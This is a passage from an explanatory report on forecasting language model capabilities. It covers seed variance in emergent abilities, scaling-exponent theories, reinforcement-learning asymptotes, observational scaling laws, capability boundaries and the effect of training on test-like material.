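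The team checked whether its scoring method had created the two groups, as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued for many apparent jumps. It replaced exact-answer scoring with the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, which changes continuously, and the two groups remained. There was also a real threshold, since single-layer models never managed the longer numbers despite being perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Some runs succeeded with three layers, but larger models were needed before most runs succeeded, so someone with one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

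Suppose the chance of acquiring an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes, and a developer trains one model at each. The probability of seeing a clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes from then on, is about 57%, and luck would determine the size at which the jump came. In about 41% of cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded, and a forecaster might conclude that the ability doesn't depend on scale. Neither pattern would reveal the steady rise in the underlying probability.

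Large language model training runs cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating the process 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the models split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test showed that it was very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

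The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no such split at 10%. All of its runs scored roughly at the guessing level or better, which suggests that scale makes the outcome more reliable. But the team trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so scale may not be the only reason. The ability that separated the clusters, using the multiple-choice format, was also modest. The random restart affected only the top of a model that had already learned a great deal.

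These experiments held the recipe and scale constant but not the loss, so they show directly that recipe and scale don't always determine whether a small model acquires a particular ability. They also count against the equal-loss claim if the successful and unsuccessful runs have nearly the same loss on general text, which is plausible for a narrow skill. If long additions made up one token in 10,000, and mastering them cut the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss would change by only 0.0002, too little for a forecaster to tell the two kinds of run apart.

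Chance probably matters much less for averages over many tasks. The checkpoints behind the loss-to-loss curves came from several seeds, and they still lay along common curves. If twenty unrelated abilities each have an even chance of appearing, most models will acquire between seven and thirteen of them, and their average scores will be similar even though they acquire different abilities. But a capability milestone often concerns a single ability, and people are most interested in it when some systems have only just begun to succeed, which is when the seed has the greatest influence.

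A forecast of such a milestone has to be probabilistic, combining the chance that a run acquires the ability with the score it would get if it did. A few repeated runs are not enough to estimate that chance. If the true value is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 29 percentage points with three seeds and still about 6 with 80. Running 80 seeds costs little for the smallest models in a scaling ladder, but a developer usually trains the largest model only once, and even a perfectly calibrated 70% forecast of success will be followed by failure 30% of the time.

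## What sets the final level, and what only changes the cost of reaching it

A new recipe can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, or it can raise the limit at which more compute stops helping. The choice between the old recipe and the new one affects only the compute needed to reach a milestone if that milestone lies below both recipes' limits. If it lies between the two limits, only the recipe with the higher limit can reach it.

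### Telling a saving from a higher limit

A forecaster can tell the two apart by estimating how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one, and checking whether that ratio changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. The table shows it for the running example, in which the old recipe has an irreducible loss of 1.8, a compute exponent of 0.175 and a loss of 2.2 on its largest run so far. The recipes in the second and third rows also start from a loss of 2.2.

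| New recipe | Ratio at the compute of the largest run so far | At 100 times that | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss 20% lower at every scale | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Exponent of 0.2 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Irreducible loss of 1.75 | 1 | 2.6 | 53 | No amount is enough |

A constant ratio means that the new recipe only saves money. With a better exponent, the saving grows steadily, but the old recipe can still catch up with enough spending on compute. With a lower floor, the ratio becomes infinite at a finite loss, and no amount of compute gets the old recipe below that loss. Over the first hundredfold increase, the last two rows are similar (1.9 against 2.6), and few developers can afford to go further just to tell them apart. A theory of what sets the exponents and the floor would help distinguish the two cases.

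### Why the exponents take their values

Several theories derive the exponents from the data. Suppose a text contains many patterns, that the i-th most important one accounts for a share of the predictable variation proportional to i to the power −(1 + α), and that a model of size N learns the N most important. What it has not learned is then

$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

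which is a power law in N, with an exponent that belongs to the data. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a more careful version of this idea, using artificial data and a linear model on top of random nonlinear features. Scaling laws appeared only when the strengths of the data's independent directions of variation themselves followed a power law. The nonlinear features mattered because they extended that power law as the model grew.

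In their theory, the artificial data come from a finite number of underlying features, and the loss plateaus once the model or the training set exceeds that number. Nobody knows the corresponding number for human language, so the theory gives a reason to expect a plateau but no way to predict where it will occur. The theory also assumes perfect optimisation, so it can't be used to predict how long training takes.

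Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted an exponent for real text from measurements of the text. Their argument concerns how far back a model can usefully look. Words that are n tokens apart are related, but the strength of the relation falls as n to the power −β. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any relation weaker than about P to the power −1/2. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance over which the model can learn to use context:

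$$n^{*} \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The uncertainty about the next token also falls as the model sees more context. It approaches a final value, H∞, and the excess above that value shrinks as n to the power −γ. Substituting n* gives the law for the loss:

$$L - H_{\infty} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, the team measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much text, the useful context should become 3.7 times as long and the excess loss should fall by 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Transformers trained on the two collections matched both predictions within the margins of error, and the predictions required no constants fitted to the loss curves. Mamba gave the same γ as the transformers, which supports the claim that γ is a property of the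 text.

Cagnetta and colleagues raise the possibility that a broad class of deep architectures shares these exponents and differs only in the constant in front. A better architecture would then behave like the first row of the table. But one older type of network has done better than transformers on simple artificial languages, so a class with better exponents may exist. Their tests reached useful contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas current systems accept 100,000 or more. The theory also implies that the loss stops following the law when n* reaches the length of the context window, which developers control.

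A rival explanation is that wider models have lower loss because the concepts they store overlap less. A language model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. The width is at most a few thousand, but there are more than 50,000 tokens alone, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. When many directions are spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, and each overlap adds a little error when one concept is mistaken for another. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the loss in a toy model therefore fell as 1/m across a wide range of data.

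They then fitted four families of released language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on width had an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. As the width grows without limit, the fitted loss approaches a value above zero, which they attribute to the unpredictability of language. In the toy model, however, the exponent depended on training. Under strong weight decay, an optimiser setting that shrinks parameters, the model represented only the most common features, and the exponent then depended on how often each feature occurred.

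*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), a position paper that combines superposition with two further mechanisms, shows the conflict between the two approaches most clearly. It puts the exponent at 1/3 for data and 1 for both width and depth. With the best proportions of data, width and depth, the exponent for compute is 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute. Data and architecture would affect only the coefficients. Ten times as much text should cut the data part of the loss by 54%, compared with 28 to 35% under the theory based on language statistics.

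Liu and Gore propose that different factors set the scaling exponent early and late in training. In their account, a model at first spreads its probabilities widely, and the statistics of the text set the exponent. Later it becomes confident about most tokens, and the mathematics of turning scores into probabilities forces an exponent of 1/3. Published data exponents for Hoffmann and colleagues' models, 0.28 originally and 0.37 in a reanalysis, are fairly close to 1/3. But most of Liu and Gore's fits hold the exponents at the predicted values and omit undertrained models, so they show that the theory is compatible with the data but don't rule out other exponents. Compute exponents also vary more than a universal law would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 on small models and cite 0.154 for Hoffmann's, which used different text and a different tokenizer. The small models may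 also have still been in the early stage.

These theories differ more on how fast the loss falls than on how low it can go. In all of them, the loss can fall to a floor set by the text if the model, the dataset and the context window are large enough. If that is right, a new architecture mainly changes the resources needed to reach a low loss on a given body of text. We can't infer the limit on a task score from this, and the evidence is different after pretraining.

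### Limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning shows its limits sooner than pretraining does. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the subject (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. The average pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

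$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. A lower C_mid or a higher B reduces the compute needed to approach A, but only A changes the pass rate at which the curve levels off.

Well past the curve's midpoint, the remaining gap to the limit A is proportional to compute, C, raised to the power −B. For the team's largest run the fitted B was 1.7, so each doubling of compute removes about 70% of the gap. In the pretraining example, a doubling removes only 11% of the reducible loss. The limit of a reinforcement-learning run is therefore much easier to see, though the estimate still depends on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that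 the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted limit to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% from both starting points, and the run leveled off near 65%.

The team started from a common baseline method and changed one design choice at a time. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the fitted asymptote from 52% to 61%, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model had been computing slightly different probabilities. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the parameters, also raised it considerably. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised it too. Choices such as how to average the loss or rescale the rewards mainly affected efficiency.

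Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. This time all the asymptotes were within about 2 percentage points of one another, which is within the variation they allow for between repeated runs. The new loss function had earlier appeared to raise the limit, but here it only made training faster, since going back to the old one lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 and hardly changed A.

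There are two plausible explanations. The other parts of ScaleRL may prevent the problem that the new loss function had solved. Or the early asymptotes may have been wrong, since the team estimated them from runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, some of which became unstable soon afterwards. Higher numerical precision made little difference in ScaleRL with the 8-billion-parameter model but helped again with a larger mixture-of-experts model. It is therefore risky to say that a design choice changes the asymptote, or only the compute needed to reach it, without naming the rest of the recipe. The paper is also inconsistent about the method for generating answers while training continues. The abstract lists it among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but an appendix includes it among the few that shift the asymptote.

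The team predicted the largest run's later scores by fitting a curve to its first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolating to 100,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely, and fitting the whole run changed the estimated asymptote by only one point. But this extrapolation covers only a doubling of compute, when the curve was already flattening. For the mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the scores up to 45,000.

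The fitted limit, A, applies to one starting model and one set of practice problems, and it describes performance on new problems of the same kind. In runs with small batches, scores on separate tests stopped improving while the pass rate on these held-back problems was still rising. A forecaster who treats A as the limit for a milestone measured by another test could therefore be too optimistic.

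### Choosing between a fast recipe and a slow one

The two hypothetical recipes below both start from a pass rate of 20%. The fast one has an asymptote of 50%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.5. The slow one has an asymptote of 65%, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.2.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 25.7% |
| 2,000 | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.7% | 39.5% |
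| 8,000 | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| 16,000 | 49.5% | 56.1% |
| 64,000 | 49.9% | 63.0% |

A developer who compares scores at 4,000 GPU-hours will choose the fast recipe, which is ahead by seven points. Fitting curves to the first three rows does not reliably correct this mistake. For the slow recipe, curves with asymptotes of 48% and 80% both come within about 0.6 points of all three scores. If test noise favours the lower curve, the developer will conclude that the fast recipe will stay ahead. One more doubling would rule out the lower curve, because the slow recipe scores above 48% at 8,000 GPU-hours.

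The fit fails because the slow recipe has not yet reached its midpoint. The early part of an S-shaped curve shows how fast it is rising but little about where it will level off. By 4,000 hours the fast recipe has already slowed down, so its asymptote is easy to estimate. A developer should compare fitted asymptotes only after both curves have begun to level off, or report the full range of asymptotes that fit the data.

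Khatri and colleagues saw real crossings of this kind. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, and small batches looked better until large ones overtook them. Which recipe is better also depends on the milestone. In the example, the fast recipe reaches 45% after about 2,900 GPU-hours and the slow one after about 6,000, but only the slow one reaches 55%, after about 14,000 GPU-hours.

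### Savings that grow with scale

In pretraining, a method can also look unimpressive in small runs and prove valuable in large ones even if it has no effect on the final level. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods among the advances made between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from small transformers and measured how much more compute the models needed without them. Most components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

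They then trained a range of sizes of both transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. But a transformer without the refinements made after 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one. In the first table, the refinements therefore belong in the top row and the transformer itself in the second.

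This does not necessarily contradict the suggestion that deep architectures share the same exponents, because the LSTMs had only one layer and Cagnetta and colleagues expected shallow networks to do worse. The models were also very small, with at most 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling.

The result changes the interpretation of past progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient over the same period, and found negligible changes in the exponents. It relied on historical models, and the later ones usually also had more compute, so the effects of algorithms and compute were hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, and reach 3,360-fold by extrapolating to the scale of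 2023. The transformer and the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of the extrapolated gain on a logarithmic scale.

The measured size of gains in algorithmic efficiency depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. A forecaster who adds a fixed yearly rate of algorithmic progress to the growth in compute may therefore count part of the growth in compute twice. If spending on compute stalled, some of the algorithmic progress would stall too.

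Savings that grow with scale can also mislead a forecaster who compares two methods only on small runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows as a power of compute, it is a factor of about 1.24 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.4 at 10²³. A forecaster who measured the saving at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and assumed it was constant would overestimate the reducible loss of a 10²³ FLOP run by about 12%. As with any change of recipe, the forecaster can correct this by training a new ladder, a series of runs of increasing size, with the new method.

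Davidson thinks the bias is small when a company measures its progress often. In his example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ for the same result, a gain of about 3. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company could run the 2026 algorithms on 2025's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, a gain of 2.5. The two figures are close over one year but could be very different over a decade of rising compute. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

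*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by whichever is smaller, compute or the quality of the algorithms. Once algorithm quality matches compute, better algorithms bring no benefit until compute grows. But the paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might search for methods that work better with a fixed amount of compute, and the past record would then understate what they could find.

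### An upper bound from human imitation

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, which studies trends in AI, proposed avoiding these questions by asking how low a model's loss would have to be before nobody could tell its output from a person's over a whole task. They argued that if a model could write research papers that experts could not distinguish from real ones, it could do the work that such papers require. The compute needed to reach that loss is an upper bound on the compute needed to automate the task, because a developer may find a way that uses less.

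The calculation begins with a judge who knows exactly how probable every text is, both from a person and from the model. If the law's irreducible loss equals the true unpredictability of human text, the reducible loss, ε, is the average evidence per token that the judge gets from reading human text. Evidence adds up over tokens. A judge who begins with even odds and wants odds of 99 to 1 needs a total of ln 99, or about 4.6, so the number of tokens required is roughly

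$$k \approx \frac{4.6\,s}{\varepsilon}$$

Real people are worse than the ideal judge at spotting differences. Epoch allowed for this with a slowdown factor, s, which is how many times as much text a person needs as the ideal judge. The forecaster sets k to the length of the task, solves for ε, and uses a scaling law to convert ε into compute.

The bound depends heavily on how much more text human readers need than an ideal judge. With the constants of the running example (not Epoch's), a task of 10,000 tokens and an ideal judge require a reducible loss of 0.00046, which would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ times the compute of the largest run so far. If people need 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, a reducible loss of 0.023 is enough, and the factor falls to about 12 million.

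It also depends on having enough data. When parameters and tokens grow together, 12 million times the compute means about 3,500 times the text. A developer whose largest run used 100 billion tokens would need 350 trillion, nearly 20 times what Marin used for its 535-billion-parameter model. Much of that text would have to resemble the task, because a law fitted to web text may not hold for research papers. Liu and Gore argue that training is limited more by the number of steps than by the supply of new text, so reusing data might be enough once the collection is large and varied. Bryant and Liu's formula gives less reason for confidence in reuse, because it adds extra loss for repeated text.

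The estimate also depends on the irreducible loss. Under the rival law from the earlier example, which has a floor of 1.7 and fits the same ladder almost as well, reaching a reducible loss of 0.023 would take about 900 million times the compute, rather than 12 million times. The required reducible loss is smaller than the difference between the two floors, so the calculation relies on the part of the law that forecasters know least about. If the loss plateaus as Maloney and colleagues describe, the result isn't a bound.

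Even an exact forecast of the loss would leave doubts about what it means, because an average can hide rare mistakes. Suppose a model writes like an expert except that, at each token, it has a 0.046% chance of writing something no expert would. Its reducible loss is 0.00046, just low enough for the 10,000-token task, but it has a 99% chance of making at least one such mistake during the task. Under the looser requirement for human judges, it could make one about every 43 tokens. A reader might overlook these mistakes, but they could still make a proof or program fail.

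A paper also reports experimental results that nobody can predict from the preceding text, so they count towards the irreducible loss. A model with the lowest possible loss would generate results as plausible as real ones, and in the same proportions, but it could not determine which were true without running the experiments. Matching the text of papers would therefore not be enough to do the research.

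These objections make the bound less secure, but it may also be far too high, because a model can be useful even when its output is easy to recognise as machine-written. For example, a proof can be correct even if its style is obviously mechanical.

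## Forecasting across developers and post-training methods

Forecasters outside a laboratory have no scaling ladder and usually can't measure the loss of a rival's models. They have published benchmark scores for hundreds of released models, but different developers trained them on different data and post-trained them in different ways. A forecast based on these scores relies on some form of the cross-recipe claim.

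### Reducing many scores to a few factors

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, starts from the scores of 77 base models (models before post-training) on eight benchmarks. The models belong to 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2.

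Scores on the eight tests tend to rise together, so a few numbers per model can summarise the table. The researchers found these numbers, called capability factors, by principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first factor explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all eight tests, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third is mainly about programming.

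The forecast then takes three equations, written here with relabelled symbols:

$$B_i \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \log_{10} C + \nu_f, \qquad Q \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^{\top} S + \alpha)$$

B_i is a model's score on benchmark i, S is its list of capability factors, C is its training compute, and Q is its accuracy on the task to be forecast. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the hinted laws, and h is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1. The subscript f marks the only parameters that differ between families, θ and ν. The method therefore assumes that families convert compute into capability at different rates, but that two models with the same factors will do equally well on a new task regardless of who built them.

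Within each family, the first factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. With C in units of 10²¹ FLOP, the line for Llama 2 was 0.52 log C − 0.92, and the line for Qwen1.5, an earlier generation of the Qwen models, was 0.43 log C − 0.52. At 10²³ FLOP, these lines give 0.34 for Qwen1.5 and 0.12 for Llama 2, so Llama 2 would need about 2.7 times as much compute to match Qwen1.5. At 10²⁴ FLOP it would need only 1.8 times as much, because its line is steeper. The researchers used this kind of conversion to express every model's compute in "Llama-2-equivalent" terms.

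The last equation converts the factors into a task score. For a word-unscrambling test, the fitted curve gives a score of 9% at 8.4 × 10²² Llama-2-equivalent FLOP, 43% at ten times that compute, and 85% at a hundred times.

### How well the factors predicted

The researchers fitted the curves to the 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that and removed GSM8K from the inputs to keep the test from being too easy. All four tasks in the table come from the earlier list of emergent abilities. The errors are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points.

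| Task | Error when predicting from capability factors | Error when predicting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

The team also registered its formulas in May 2024, checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and reports that the predictions remained accurate. On two tests of agents, systems in which a model takes many actions in sequence, it held out the top tenth of models, which left only three forecasts to check. Those for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on one test were off by about 1.5 points, and the one for GPT-4 on the other test was off by about 6. The models in this study predate OpenAI's o1, which began the practice of spending much more computation on each answer.

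The strong models' factors came from their own benchmark scores, so the method predicted existing models' scores on one test from their scores on others. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, a forecaster must also predict its factors, and a new family has no line to predict them from. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a law that explicitly estimates the differences between families, but a forecaster still needs a way to estimate a new family's difference.

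Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested the method on 19 reasoning tasks, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. For each task, Kearns fitted a prediction to the lowest-scoring 80% of models and applied it to the rest. Factors computed from the other 18 tasks predicted results better than parameter count alone on all 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.47 against 3.56. These errors are on a logit scale, where one unit is the distance from 50% to 73%, so the typical error was still large, although a single task accounts for over a third of the total.

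Kearns objects that the first factor is mostly a proxy for model size, and so does not measure a capability. This objection matters less for forecasting than for understanding what a model can do in general, because the factor predicted scores better than size did. However, in a similar analysis of other models, only the first of the three main factors clearly rose with pretraining compute. Compute can therefore suggest a future model's general level of performance, but not whether it will be unusually good at a particular skill such as programming.

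Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared predictors on 38 models, fitting to older models and testing on newer ones. The first capability factor predicted benchmark scores with an error of 6.8 points. The error was 8.0 points for ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and 10.2 for training compute. For the best models of each period, the team also predicted the factor itself and used that prediction to estimate benchmark scores. The error was 10.5 points when they predicted the factor from compute and 8.2 when they predicted it from release date. They suggest that release date works well because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute.

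### The best that a budget can buy

A developer planning a training run may want to know what good teams, rather than average ones, achieve with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this level, called a capability boundary. The study combines about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. Each evaluation pairs a post-trained model's score with the compute used to pretrain its base model. Hundreds of post-trained models can share one base, and their scores vary widely despite identical pretraining compute.

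The average of those scores depends on how many poor versions people released, and the maximum rises with the number of models tested. If scores at some level of compute follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 50 models will be about 11 points above the average and the best of 500 about 15, even if nobody's methods change. A single outlier can also distort the maximum. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, while the next best model from that base scored 8%.

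Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models at a given compute do not exceed. They describe it with an S-shaped curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + bz), \qquad b \ge 0$$

To fit the curve, they use an asymmetric penalty called the pinball loss. If r is a model's score minus the curve's value, the penalty is

$$\rho(r) = \max(0.98\,r,\; -0.02\,r)$$

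A model 10 points above the curve costs 49 times as much as one 10 points below it. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 units for every model above it and costs 0.02 for every model below. The two effects balance when 2% of models are above the curve, which is the definition of the 98th percentile. Because the penalty has a sharp corner at zero, the team replaces it with a smooth approximation that is easier to minimise:

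$$\ell(r) = \tfrac{1}{50}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{50r}\right) - 0.02\,r$$

The team divided the leaderboard models into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025, fitted an S-shaped curve to each of the first three and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a fairly lenient test. If the share is 2 points too low, twice as many models as intended score above the curve, and a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The test also covered only compute levels that appeared in both periods, so it shows that the curve was stable from one period to the next, but not that forecasters can extend it to larger training runs.

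The new evaluations, which Zhang and colleagues released as a dataset called Proteus-2k, add models up to March 2026. Nearly all of these models still fell below the old boundaries, except on the hardest level of MATH, where the boundary kept advancing, mainly among models with the most compute. A separate fit by model size and date puts the boundary on that level for models with 13 billion parameters at 3% at the start of the data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the boundary for models of this size rose from 15% to 52%. Part of both increases probably comes from longer pretraining, since models of the same size can differ in compute.

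### Reading a boundary

The table gives the estimated boundary for a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, from a fit that pools the models across periods.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th percentile | Typical gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Large | Rose at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
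| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Large | Kept advancing |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

The GPQA entry means that about 98% of models post-trained from such a base would score 42.4% or less. It doesn't predict the next model's score. Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as a level a developer can expect to reach with high probability, but only one observed model in fifty exceeded it. Their description is reasonable for a developer with a strong post-training team but too optimistic for others.

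The 53.9% entry for MATH is out of date. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the fit by size and date suggests that the best recent models of that size reach 94%. The lower figure comes from pooling old and new models while the boundary was moving.

Current frontier models also score far above the GPQA entry. By early 2026, leading companies were reporting scores above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a selected part of the test. These scores don't refute the boundary, because the models used much more than 10²⁴ FLOP and the companies let them reason at length before answering, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the leaderboard's fixed procedure. But they do show that the entry is a poor guide to the best score anyone can obtain. When the team fitted closed models from the leading companies, scores on GPQA Diamond still rose clearly with pretraining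 compute, but scores on MATH and a mock AIME showed no such pattern.

A forecaster can use the boundary to detect such changes. Among 100 new models, about two should exceed it. If eight do, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the forecaster should refit the curve to recent releases. The probability of eight or more exceeding it by chance is about one in a thousand if the models are independent, though models that share a base are not. An excess this large indicates that something other than pretraining compute has changed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

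### Training on material close to the test

Developers often know which tests their models will face, and may include question-and-answer examples in pretraining or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and consider it legitimate or at least unavoidable. It differs from contamination, in which the test's actual questions leak into the training data.

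They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored much higher. They then fine-tuned every model on the same relevant material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and retested them.

| Test | Newer models' lead at equal compute, in points | Difference after equal fine-tuning |
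|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, with lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, with lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had no significant lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in their normal format, which doesn't list the options. A significant lead appeared only when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, and the lead on MMLU disappeared when they dropped the letters. Most of the apparent progress on MMLU therefore came from greater skill at multiple-choice questions, rather than greater knowledge or memorised answers.

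After fine-tuning, scores followed pretraining compute more closely than before, so fine-tuning removed the difference between old and new models without removing the effect of scale. Fine-tuning only the older models also recreated leads of about the original size.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 2, Qwen1.5 and Pythia had very similar trends after equal fine-tuning. This changes how to interpret a family's "efficiency" in the observational laws. Qwen1.5's 2.7-fold advantage over Llama 2 in the earlier example may reflect how much test-like material it had seen more than how well its developer used compute. The similar trends also support the cross-recipe claim, but only for models that have had the same preparation for the test.

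If developers prepare more for a test each year, a forecast based on older models will underestimate the scores of new models. A trend fitted to both older and newer models will overestimate scores on a new test that nobody has prepared for, because part of the trend comes from preparation rather than general progress. By one measure, the improvement in scores per unit of compute since November 2023 was about six times smaller after correcting for preparation.

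Fine-tuning all models equally before testing corrects for both errors, provided the forecaster can modify the models and has suitable training data. It also makes weak models more informative. On MMLU, scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP without fine-tuning and at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this shift to estimate when larger models will show an ability without fine-tuning.

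For closed models, a forecaster can look for contamination only by comparing scores on different tests. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME questions became public did better on them than expected from their scores on an older mathematics test. Across 90 models, the later ones had a small advantage that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), but modest contamination remains possible.

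### Reinforcement learning and stronger teachers

Reinforcement learning raises scores without adding to pretraining compute. A curve fitted to models that had little of it will therefore underestimate the scores of later models that had more, especially on mathematics and other tasks whose answers a program can check. But if developers increased both kinds of training together in the fitted models, the curve will include gains from reinforcement learning and overestimate the scores from a run that increases pretraining alone.

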